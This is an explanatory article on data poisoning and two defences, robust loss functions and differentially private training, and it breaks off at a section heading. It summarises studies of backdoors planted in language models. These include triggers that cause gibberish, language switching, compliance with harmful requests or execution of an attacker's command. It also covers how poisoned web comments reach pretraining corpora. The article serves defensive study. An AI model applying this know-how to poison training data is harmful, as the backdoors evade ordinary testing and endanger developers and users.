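# Robust loss functions and differentially private training as defences against data poisoning

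## How a few corrupted training examples change a model

Data poisoning means altering, adding or removing training examples to change how a machine-learning model behaves. It is possible because models learn their behaviour from data, and developers of large models write very little of that data themselves. They collect the rest from the public web, users and contractors, in quantities too large for anyone to read. Researchers have poisoned spam filters, recommendation systems, speech recognisers and, more recently, large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some defences try to find and remove the bad examples. Robust loss functions and differentially private training keep every example but limit how much any one of them can contribute to training.

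### How an example enters the model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters; a large language model has billions. Write θ for all of them together. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) scores how badly the model fits an example z. For a classifier the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all n examples small:

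L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

No formula gives the minimum for a neural network, so training goes downhill in small steps. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ; z) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. At each step the training program draws a batch of b examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − (η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ), summed over the batch

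Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step length. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. Most practical variants rescale the step but start from the same sum.

Each example affects the model through its own gradient, which is one term in a sum, so whoever controls the example controls that term. Fifty examples whose gradients point the same way have fifty times the effect of one, while gradients from clean examples partly cancel when they point in different directions. The formula also sets no limit on the length of a gradient, and an example that the model fits very badly tends to produce a long one. This helps the model learn what it doesn't yet know, but it also makes a planted example dangerous.

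### What an attacker may want, and what an attacker may do

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that make a spam filter score legitimate mail as spam, so that its owner can no longer rely on it. Targeted poisoning changes the output only on chosen inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a speech recogniser misrecognises a particular digit when a particular person speaks it. Backdoor poisoning makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a trigger, a feature that the attacker can add to any input later. For example, a classifier might read handwritten digits correctly, except that it outputs 7 whenever there is a white patch in the corner of the image. Ordinary testing will miss a backdoor because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

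In the standard threat model, the attacker can change the labels, the inputs or both in k of the n training examples. The attacker knows the training method, including any built-in defence, but cannot change the other examples or the training program. Many real attackers have less control or knowledge. A dishonest labelling contractor might control only the labels, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) considers an attacker who can plant text on the web without knowing how anyone will train on it. Theorists still prefer to assume the strong attacker because a guarantee against that attacker also covers weaker ones, and because a defence that depends on secrecy stops working once somebody publishes it.

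An attacker of this kind is very different from random label noise, which flips labels by chance at some rate. Suppose that 1% of the labels in a set of 100,000 photographs are wrong. If the 1,000 errors are random, about two of the 200 photographs of some rare bird will have a wrong label, and the 198 correct ones will outweigh them. An attacker who can change 1,000 labels can mislabel all 200 and still change 800 others. Many guarantees for robust losses don't cover such an attacker, because they assume that errors don't depend on the content of the individual example. An attacker can also write new inputs, while label noise leaves the inputs unchanged.

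### Count and fraction

The size of an attack can be measured by the number of corrupted examples, k, or by their fraction of the training set, k/n. As the dataset grows, a fixed k becomes a smaller fraction of it. For example, ten thousand documents are 1% of a million and 0.001% of a billion.

There is a good argument for the fraction. Let ε = k/n. The average loss then splits into a clean part and a poisoned part, (1 − ε)L_clean + εL_poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, work out what the poisoned part does when the clean loss has a firm minimum at θ₀, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction from that point. To first order in ε the minimum moves by

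−ε H⁻¹ g

where g is the average gradient of the poisoned examples at θ₀ and H is the matrix of curvatures of the clean loss. The shift is proportional to the fraction. Keep k fixed, double the clean data, and the shift halves. On this account a big dataset protects itself.

The effect also depends on H, which measures how strongly the clean data constrain the parameters in each direction. Where the constraint is weak, even a small influence from corrupted examples moves the parameters a long way. A trigger that never occurs in clean data is the extreme case, because no clean example constrains the model's response to it. The curvature in that direction may be close to zero, so the argument that a small fraction of corrupted examples has only a small effect no longer applies.

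In one pass through the data, each example enters a single batch and contributes η/b times its gradient, where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. This holds whatever the number of training examples n, so k poisoned examples together move the parameters by about kη/b times their average gradient. More clean data means more steps, but if those steps don't counteract the poisoned updates, the total effect depends on k alone. This argument is only rough, because a trigger shares parameters with ordinary text and developers change η and b as models grow. It suggests why a backdoor might depend on the number of poisoned examples even if general damage depends on their fraction of the data.

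Halder and colleagues measured general damage by pretraining language models at different poison rates and comparing them with otherwise identical models trained on clean data. The loss of quality on clean text roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the data. Their theorem for smooth problems predicts a = 2, but the measured exponents were not whole numbers and drifted with model size and training time. So the poisoned fraction looks like the right variable for general damage, but the simple formula doesn't fully capture how real networks respond to it.

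### The experiment with 250 documents

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned the pretraining of language models (the long first phase, on general text) mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for balancing model size against data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and used three random seeds for each configuration, for a total of 72 models.

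The implanted backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable from one token to the next. The text was visibly damaged once perplexity rose by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well across sizes even though this fraction fell by a factor of more than twenty. When the amount of clean data was halved or doubled, the backdoor still appeared after the model had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned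 documents. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for the four model sizes nearly coincide throughout training.

A second set of pretraining runs resumed from saved copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples seen. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into each batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and that denser packing uses up the examples in fewer steps.

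The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter phase that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the success rate. The researchers fitted a curve to these runs:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

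By that curve, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that the fitted form is sensitive to the choice of data and of allowed operations, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The weak dependence on n is more reliable because it also appears in their raw results. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000.

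The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs with 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate by a factor of sixteen raised the k needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. This increase is consistent with the update rule, where η scales every change to the weights, although k rose by much less than sixteenfold.

### How far the result carries

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models of at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. They did not establish whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic later training, but their results suggest that it is fragile. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. About 100 corrective examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. They also did not test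 a training method that limits how much any single example contributes.

Work from 2026 mostly supports measuring backdoor poison by the number of examples, but mostly undermines 250 as a rule of thumb. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean fine-tuning data separately over 161 runs. They found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, but the threshold was at least 750. Hu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2025 study, tested a harder behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs the attacker's command when it meets a trigger. With poison at 0.1% of the pretraining text, the backdoor survived later training on clean data and was stronger in larger models. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the earlier figure of 250, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts even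 with 32 attempts at each, against 20% in a comparable run at the 0.1% rate. These results come from single runs, but the gap is large.

How easily a given behaviour can be implanted also varies from model to model in ways nobody has explained, so no single threshold will fit every case. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor causing misclassification worked almost perfectly in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters but hardly at all in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama-3.1-8B was the model most vulnerable to a backdoor that switches off refusals.

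Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a poisoning attack succeed, whereas on the fraction view it can only dilute one. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned examples showed no backdoor, but when they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, without the trigger, the trigger worked 72% of the time. In a small digit classifier with a white-patch trigger, adding 9,000 clean images to 500 poisoned ones raised the attack's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. They suggest that in poisoned data alone the trigger always accompanies the task, so the model doesn't learn to link the odd behaviour to the trigger in particular, and that clean examples supply the contrast. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

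An attacker must first get k documents into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated the path of a comment posted on a web page. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages; 71.9% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. The combined chance is about 0.13% per page, so placing 250 documents would take attempts on between 100,000 and a million pages. Automation makes that feasible, though not easy. In its own account of the 2025 study, which its researchers carried out with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the AI company Anthropic argues that getting documents into the corpus limited attackers more than the number of documents needed. Graf and colleagues also found that a planted preference between two brands, strong after pretraining,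 had mostly faded after instruction tuning in their larger models.

### Finding bad examples or capping all of them

Goldblum and colleagues divide defences into those that detect poisoning and those that train in a way that resists it. Detection removes the harmful examples and lets the clean ones keep their full effect. If a small fixed number of poisoned examples is enough to corrupt a model, though, detection has to be nearly perfect. For example, if 250 documents are enough and an attacker gets 1,000 into the corpus, a filter that catches three quarters of them still leaves enough for the attack to work. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about filters and add that their poisoned examples read as ordinary prose. The results of Clarke and colleagues show another problem with detection, because a developer who tested the suspect examples by training on them alone could find them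 harmless.

Robust loss functions and differentially private training limit the influence of every training example, so the defender doesn't need to identify the poisoned ones. A robust loss flattens the penalty on examples that the model fits badly, while differentially private training clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds noise. These limits also reduce what the model learns from honest examples, especially unusual ones, which may need a large gradient to affect the model. Because the limit applies to each example separately, k poisoned examples can together have up to k times the influence allowed for one. A limit that makes a single poisoned document's effect negligible may therefore not do the same for 250.

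## Bounded influence in statistical estimation

Statisticians studied how to limit the influence of a single data point decades before anyone poisoned a neural network. They mostly worried about gross measurement errors, and most of their theory concerns the small problem of estimating one number from several readings. That problem can be worked through by hand, and the same formulas apply when the one number is replaced by a list of model parameters.

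### Estimating one number

Suppose five instruments measure the same quantity and give 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11. The mean and the median are both 10. If someone replaces one of the 10s with 1000, the mean rises to 208 and the median stays at 10. A false reading of a million would raise the mean to 200,008 and still leave the median at 10.

Both estimates minimise a loss. Write r = x − θ for the residual, the gap between a reading x and the estimate θ. The mean is the θ that makes the sum of r²/2 smallest, and the median makes the sum of |r| smallest. An M-estimator is any estimate that minimises Σ ρ(xᵢ − θ) for some chosen function ρ. Peter Huber, who introduced M-estimators in the 1960s, proposed a ρ that combines these two, now called the Huber loss:

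ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − c²/2 if |r| > c

At the minimum, Σ ψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0, where ψ is the slope of ρ. One can think of ψ as the pull of a reading on the estimate. For the mean, ψ(r) = r, so the pull grows with the reading's distance from the estimate. For the Huber loss, the pull grows in the same way up to the threshold c and then stays at c. The Huber estimate approaches the mean as c becomes very large and the median as c approaches zero.

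With c = 1, the Huber estimate for the readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1000 is 10.33. At that value, the 1000 pulls upward with strength 1, the maximum, and the 11 with strength 0.67. The 9 pulls downward with strength 1 and the two 10s with strength 0.33 each, so the pulls balance. The table shows what happens when an attacker also replaces the 11 and then another 10.

| Readings replaced by 1000 | Mean | Median | Huber estimate (c = 1) |
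|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 of 5 | 208 | 10 | 10.33 |
| 2 of 5 | 405.8 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 3 of 5 | 603.8 | 1000 | 999.33 |

Huber also considered readings that follow a normal distribution, except for a fraction ε that comes from an unknown symmetric distribution. He proved that, with a c suited to ε, his estimator has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples. But an attacker has no reason to plant readings symmetrically. Readings planted on one side shift the estimate, and for poisoning the size of that shift matters more than the variance.

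### The influence function

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the shift by treating an estimator as a function of the whole distribution of the data and taking, in essence, its first derivative. Let T(F) be the estimate for readings with distribution F. Replace a small fraction ε of them with readings at a single point x, and write δₓ for the distribution that puts everything at x. The influence function is the resulting change per unit of contamination:

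IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε, as ε goes to 0

For an M-estimator it takes a few lines to work out. The contaminated estimate T_ε still has to balance the pulls, so

(1 − ε) E[ψ(X − T_ε)] + ε ψ(x − T_ε) = 0

where E is the average over clean readings X. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives the formula found in textbooks such as *Robust Estimation*:

IF(x) = ψ(x − T) / E[ψ′(X − T)]

This is the one-parameter case of the expression −H⁻¹g from the theory of pretraining poison. The numerator is the pull of the planted reading, and the denominator is the curvature of the clean loss. For the mean, IF(x) = x − T, which is unbounded. For the Huber loss, the numerator never exceeds c, and the denominator is the share of clean readings within c of the estimate.

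A robust loss therefore caps only the numerator, the pull of a data point. If few clean readings lie near the estimate, the denominator is small, and even a capped pull can move the estimate a long way. This can happen with a backdoor trigger, which clean data never contain.

### The breakdown point

The influence function describes how very small amounts of contamination affect an estimate. For larger amounts, the breakdown point gives the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines it for a finite sample by counting replaced readings. The median of n readings breaks down when an attacker replaces (n + 1)/2 of them, rounded down, which is three when n is five. The mean breaks down when an attacker replaces a single reading, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which falls to zero as n grows.

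If an estimator shifts by the same amount as the data, its breakdown point can be at most about one half. Suppose an attacker shifts half of the readings by a huge distance s. The result could be the original sample with one half corrupted, or a copy of the whole sample shifted by s with the other half corrupted. An estimator that tolerated both kinds of corruption would have to stay near both its original value and that value plus s, which is impossible when s is large enough. The Huber estimator reaches this limit. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that a symmetric ρ with a bounded, nondecreasing ψ gives a breakdown point of 1/2.

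An estimator can ignore wild readings altogether if its ψ returns to zero for large residuals. Huber found that the breakdown point then stays at 1/2 if ρ keeps growing, and is typically slightly below 1/2 if ρ levels off. In practice, however, the minimum can be hard to find. Suppose ψ equals r for residuals up to 5 in size and zero beyond. For the readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1000, the loss is lowest at 10, but a search that starts from the mean, 208, stays there because no reading lies within 5 of it. Robust losses for neural classifiers have a similar problem when they flatten the penalty on badly fitted examples.

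### Why the two properties differ

An estimator can have bounded influence and still break down when a small fraction of the data is bad. For example, a trimmed mean might discard the five highest and five lowest of 100 readings and average the rest. One wild reading has a limited effect because the trimming removes it, but six on the same side can move the estimate arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is 6%.

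The median has the opposite combination. Its influence function is ±1/(2f), where f is the density of clean readings at the median, so its influence grows without limit as f approaches zero. For the readings 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, the median is 0, and changing one 0 to 100 moves it to 100. The breakdown point is still three out of five, because an attacker who controls one or two readings cannot move the median outside the range of the original data. Po-Ling Loh's 2025 course notes therefore list stability under small deviations and protection from catastrophe under large ones as separate aims.

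A defender usually wants to know something in between: how far can k corrupted readings move the estimate? Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, give an exact formula for M-estimators with a convex loss. The worst upward attack replaces the k lowest readings with extremely high ones, and the new estimate is where the remaining pulls balance a total of kc. For the five clean readings and c = 1, the largest possible shift is 0.5 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2 and unlimited for k = 3. Replacing the 9 does more harm than replacing a 10, because it also removes the strongest downward pull. (The same question comes up in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change an output.)

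If all the clean readings agree, the shift is kc/(n − k) as long as k is less than half of n. Ten corrupted readings out of 1,000 then move the estimate by about 0.01c, and ten out of 10,000 by about 0.001c. The shift again depends on the fraction k/n, so more clean data doesn't remove it if that fraction stays fixed. For normal readings with variance 1, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) gives the median's error as a term of order 1/√n plus a term of order ε, the corrupted fraction, and only the first term shrinks as more readings are collected.

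### An extreme input defeats the Huber loss

Most machine learning predicts an output y from an input x. In the simplest case the model is y = θx, the residual is r = y − θx, and an example's pull on the slope θ is

ψ(y − θx) · x

The Huber loss caps the residual's contribution to a point's pull on the fit, but not the input's. For example, suppose ten points lie on the line y = x, with x from 1 to 10, and an eleventh has a bad label, at x = 5 and y = 1000. Fitting a line through the origin by least squares, which uses r²/2 for every residual r, gives a slope of 13.1. The Huber loss with c = 1 limits the bad point's pull to 5 and gives a slope of 1.013.

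If the eleventh point is instead at x = 1000 and y = 0, its residual exceeds the threshold for any slope above 0.001, so it pulls the slope down with strength 1000. The ten clean points can pull it up with a combined strength of at most 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. The fitted slope is therefore about 0.000055, where the planted point's residual is small enough for the pulls to balance.

Least squares does slightly better here, with a slope of 0.000385. When the slope is near zero, the clean points have large residuals, so the Huber loss caps their influence but not that of the planted point. Statisticians call the planted point a leverage point because its input is extreme enough to dominate the fit. The last layer of a neural network has the same structure. The gradient for its weights is the output error multiplied by the features that earlier layers compute, so a loss that caps the output error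 does not limit the features.

Leverage also makes a planted example hard to spot by its loss. In the least-squares fit above, the planted point has a residual of 0.385, the smallest of the eleven. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in experiments, where coordinated outliers often have a lower loss than the real data once the model has fitted them.

### Bounding the inputs

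The simplest repair is to limit the second factor as well, by multiplying each example's pull by a weight of 1 if its input is no longer than some R and R/|x| if it is longer. No example can then pull with more than cR. In the example with R = 10, one planted point at x = 1000 now moves the slope only to 0.974. Five copies of it move the slope to 0.82, and six move it below 0.001, because six pulls of 10 exceed the clean points' maximum combined pull of 55. Each point's influence is bounded, but the fit still fails when six of the sixteen points are corrupted, well short of one half.

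The weights take very little computation. Using them assumes that the defender knows what a normal input looks like and can do without the information in unusual ones. An uncorrupted point at x = 1000 and y = 1000 would have determined the slope more precisely than the other ten together, and the weight removes most of that benefit. *Robust regression revisited* (Loh, 2023) describes a related method for data whose inputs and labels may both be corrupted, which first filters the data based on the inputs and then applies the Huber loss.

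A cap on length works less well as the number of features p grows. If each feature has a spread of about 1, a clean input has a length of about √p but extends only about 1 in any single direction. A cap that spares clean inputs must therefore allow lengths of about √p. An attacker can plant a fraction ε of the examples at that length, all pointing the same way, and shift the average pull in proportion to ε√p. With 10,000 features, poisoning 1% of the data gives a shift as large as the spread of the clean data in one direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues likewise state that naive outlier removal tolerates only a poisoned fraction of order 1/√p.

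### Trimming the largest residuals

Least trimmed squares discards a fixed number of examples, chosen so that the fit to the rest has the smallest squared error. In the eleven-point problem, the best single example to discard is the planted point, because the other ten then fit with no error. If the method keeps only a little over half of the data, and the clean inputs vary enough to determine a fit, its breakdown point is close to one half. This guarantees that the error is finite, but it can still be large.

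Searching every possible subset quickly takes too much computation. There are eleven ways to discard one example out of eleven, but about 10²⁹ ways to discard 50 out of 100. Practical programs approximate the search by fitting all the data, keeping the examples with the smallest residuals, refitting and repeating. This fails on the eleven points because the first fit has a slope near zero, which gives the clean point at x = 10 the largest residual. The program discards that point and keeps the planted one, and later refits don't reverse this.

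*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) tested a method of this kind called TORRENT, which has strong guarantees when the attacker can change only the labels. In the paper's simulation, 10% of the examples had greatly enlarged inputs and a label of 0, much like the planted point above. The errors of TORRENT, the Huber loss and least squares all grew with the number of features.

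### Robust estimation of the gradient

Prasad and colleagues observe that each step of gradient descent uses an average. The ideal gradient is the mean of the per-example gradients over the clean distribution, so a robust estimate of that mean can replace the ordinary average at every step without changing the loss function.

The estimator first removes gross outliers among the gradients. It then computes the directions in which the remaining gradients vary most, because contamination that shifts the mean substantially also adds variance in the direction of the shift. It takes the ordinary average in the half of the directions with the least variance and repeats the procedure on the other half until one direction is left.

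The guarantee for linear regression assumes that the clean loss is strongly convex, the inputs have bounded eighth moments and the noise has bounded fourth moments, which rules out very heavy tails. With unlimited data, the error in the parameters is then of order √(ε log p). The tolerable ε shrinks as log p grows and as the clean inputs become more unevenly spread across directions. In the simulation with 10% contamination, the method's error stayed near 0.1 as the number of features rose, which is about the best any method could achieve. The defender has to supply a value for ε, although choosing among candidate values by tournament worked about as well as using the true value. The main computation the method adds is a series of matrix decompositions at every training step.

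Sever, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues, saves work by checking the gradients only after training has finished. It runs in a loop:

1. Train the model normally on the current data.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the fitted parameters and subtract the average.
3. Find the single direction in which these gradients vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction, remove some of the highest scorers and return to step 1, stopping when the scores are small enough.

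Sever is based on the reasoning that corrupted examples can move the fit only if their gradients are large and point the same way, which creates high variance in that direction. In the eleven-point problem, the planted point has the smallest residual at the least-squares fit, but its gradient has length 385, while no clean gradient is longer than 100. Sever would remove the planted point in the first round.

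Sever's main theorem assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, at all parameter settings. The method then finds, with probability at least 9/10, a point where the slope of the true average loss is at most of order σ√ε, plus whatever error the base training method leaves. The bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters, although the amount of data needed does. If the loss is also strongly convex, the excess loss is of order ε.

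The error scales with √ε because an attacker can plant a fraction ε of the gradients at distance σ/√ε from the mean while adding only about σ² to the variance, no more than honest data might. This shifts the mean by ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε. Getting the error closer to ε requires stronger assumptions, such as normally distributed data, or much more computation. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) finds that robust gradient estimation is enough for robust regression but does not necessarily give the best rate.

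These guarantees concern the average loss on clean data, so a backdoored model can satisfy them, just as it can pass ordinary tests.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features. When planted emails equalled 1% of the clean data, the worst attack raised Sever's test error from 3% to 7.3%. The other methods, which included removing examples by loss, distance or gradient length, had worst-case errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. When planted emails equalled 3% of the clean data, Sever's worst-case error was 13.5%. Some planted emails escaped removal because the model at first classified them correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero, and Sever could detect them only after removing others. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less on all six troublesome attacks. On a drug-design dataset with 10% corruption, Sever had a mean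 squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data and 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods.

That is a clear improvement over the alternatives, although 1% of planted emails still more than doubled the filter's error. The experiments also tested only linear models and used a simplified removal rule that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem allows non-convex losses, so it can apply to neural networks, but the memory and computation required rise steeply. Storing the gradient of one example in a model with a billion parameters takes about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing 100,000 gradients would take 200 terabytes. A program can find the top direction without storing them all, but only by recomputing the gradients several times in every round, in addition to retraining the model.

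## Robust losses for classification with corrupted labels

Changing the loss function takes less work than estimating gradients robustly, because only one formula in the training program changes. Most robust losses for classifiers deal with wrong labels, and their designers usually had random errors in mind rather than an attacker.

### How hard an example pulls on its label

A neural classifier computes a score sⱼ for each of K classes and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

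pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The model gives the recorded label probability p, which rises at the rate p(1 − p) as that label's score rises. An example's pull on its label is the rate at which its loss falls as the score rises. By the chain rule, this pull equals p(1 − p) times the rate at which the loss falls as p rises.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p. Mean absolute error adds up the gaps between the predicted probabilities and a perfect prediction, which comes to 2 − 2p. Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) proposed in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, is (1 − p^q)/q for some q between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals half the mean absolute error at q = 1. The three pulls are:

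- cross-entropy: (1/p) · p(1 − p) = 1 − p
- mean absolute error: 2 · p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)
- generalised cross-entropy: p^(q−1) · p(1 − p) = p^q(1 − p)

| p | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error | Generalised cross-entropy (q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.093 |

Cross-entropy grows without limit as p falls, but its pull on the score never exceeds 1, much as the pull of a reading under the Huber loss never exceeds c. Under mean absolute error and generalised cross-entropy, the pull shrinks towards zero as p approaches zero. At p = 0.01, an example's pull is 50 times weaker under mean absolute error than under cross-entropy, and 25 times weaker under generalised cross-entropy. The whole per-example gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the two losses in effect weight each example's cross-entropy gradient by 2p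 and p^q respectively. They don't limit the features that multiply the pull in the last layer, so leverage points remain a problem.

The weights also slow learning. An untrained model gives every class a probability of about 1/K, so with 100 classes p starts near 0.01 even for correctly labelled examples. Zhang and Sabuncu trained on clean labels from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Cross-entropy reached 39.92% test accuracy after 7 passes through the data, while mean absolute error never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 passes. A language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens would start with p near 0.00002, where even generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 has a gradient about 1,900 times smaller than that of cross-entropy.

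### Why mean absolute error tolerates uniform noise

Uniform label noise keeps each correct label with probability 1 − τ and otherwise replaces it with one of the other K − 1 labels, all equally likely. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a simple condition under which such noise doesn't change which model is best. Write ℓⱼ for the loss that an example would have if its label were j. The loss is symmetric if

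ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_K = S

with the same constant S for every input and every model. Mean absolute error is symmetric because the probabilities add up to 1, which makes the total 2K − 2. Cross-entropy isn't, because its total grows without limit as any one probability approaches zero.

Take an input whose true label is y. Its expected loss under uniform noise is

(1 − τ)ℓ_y + (τ/(K − 1)) · (sum of ℓⱼ over the wrong labels j)

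By symmetry the sum over the wrong labels is S − ℓ_y, so the expected loss becomes

τS/(K − 1) + (1 − τK/(K − 1)) · ℓ_y

The first term is the same for every model. The second is the clean loss times a factor that is positive when τ is below (K − 1)/K. Averaging over all inputs preserves this form, so the model with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. With ten classes, this holds for any noise rate below 90%. At 40% noise the factor is 0.56, so the differences between models shrink but their order stays the same. At 80% the factor is 0.11, and the remaining differences may be hard to detect with limited data.

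The proof holds for any kind of model and any distribution of inputs, and the defender doesn't need to know τ. However, it assumes unlimited data and a training procedure that finds the minimum. Ghosh and colleagues tested the losses on six image and text datasets, averaging six runs each. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 60% noise cut the accuracy of cross-entropy from 99.4% to 58.9%, and that of mean absolute error from 99.2% to 98.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, both losses reached 78.1% with clean labels. At 60% noise, cross-entropy fell to 30.8% and mean absolute error to 53.3%. Mean absolute error was much better, but still far from the complete tolerance predicted by the theory for the ideal minimum.

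### Where an adversary breaks the proof

The proof fails at its first formula when an adversary chooses the labels. That formula replaces an example's actual label with an average over all K labels, using the same noise rate for every input. If an attacker relabels every example of some input from y to j, the expected loss for that input is ℓⱼ. Neither the true label nor the other wrong labels contribute to it, so the proof can't use the constant total S.

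A second theorem by Ghosh and colleagues lets the noise rate vary from input to input, provided that the errors at each input spread evenly over the wrong labels. If the best achievable clean loss is R and the highest rate at any input is τ_max, the model that training selects has a clean loss of at most

R / (1 − τ_max K/(K − 1))

With ten classes and a highest noise rate of 80%, the bound is nine times R, and at 90% there is no bound. The attacker described earlier mislabels all 200 photographs of a rare bird in a set of 100,000. The overall noise rate is only 0.2%, but the rate for those photographs is 100%, and they may all have the same wrong label.

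In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied how many training labels an attacker would need to flip to control one prediction of a two-class linear classifier. They looked for the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives a chosen test input the attacker's answer. They proved that finding this number exactly is NP-complete, so no method is likely to do it quickly on large datasets. Instead, they trained a classifier that strongly favours the attacker's answer and counted the training labels it got wrong. This count is an upper limit, because flipping those labels gives a dataset that the classifier fits perfectly.

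Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% to about 32% of the training labels. Telling handwritten 4s from 0s was the most fragile task, with an average of 11 flips out of 1,404 labels. For one test image of a 0, two flips were enough. For census records, the average was 2,542 flips out of 80,136 labels, or about 3%.

These figures need careful interpretation because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists. When the researchers retrained on the flipped labels, the digit classifier gave the attacker's answer only 17% of the time, and the census classifier 33%. On the eight datasets where the attack worked more than 90% of the time, it flipped between 13% and 32% of the labels. These high counts probably exaggerate the difficulty of the attack, because the definition requires a classifier to fit every label and so includes examples that a linear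 model would get wrong anyway. On the loan dataset, the new method needed 3,548 flips on average, while an older method that uses knowledge of the victim's model needed only 42. The older method found a solution for 60% of the test inputs, and its flips produced the attacker's answer 46% of the time.

The choice of loss made little difference to the pattern. Gupta and colleagues compared the hinge loss, the log loss (cross-entropy for two classes) and a modified Huber loss, using each both to choose the flips and to train the victim. In all nine combinations on the census data, flipping more labels than the computed number sharply reduced accuracy without making the attack more successful, and the other datasets showed similar trends. But all three losses are convex, so an example's pull on the model never weakens as its fit gets worse. The experiment didn't include mean absolute error or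 generalised cross-entropy, so it provides little evidence about losses that reduce the pull of badly fitted examples.

### Losses between cross-entropy and mean absolute error

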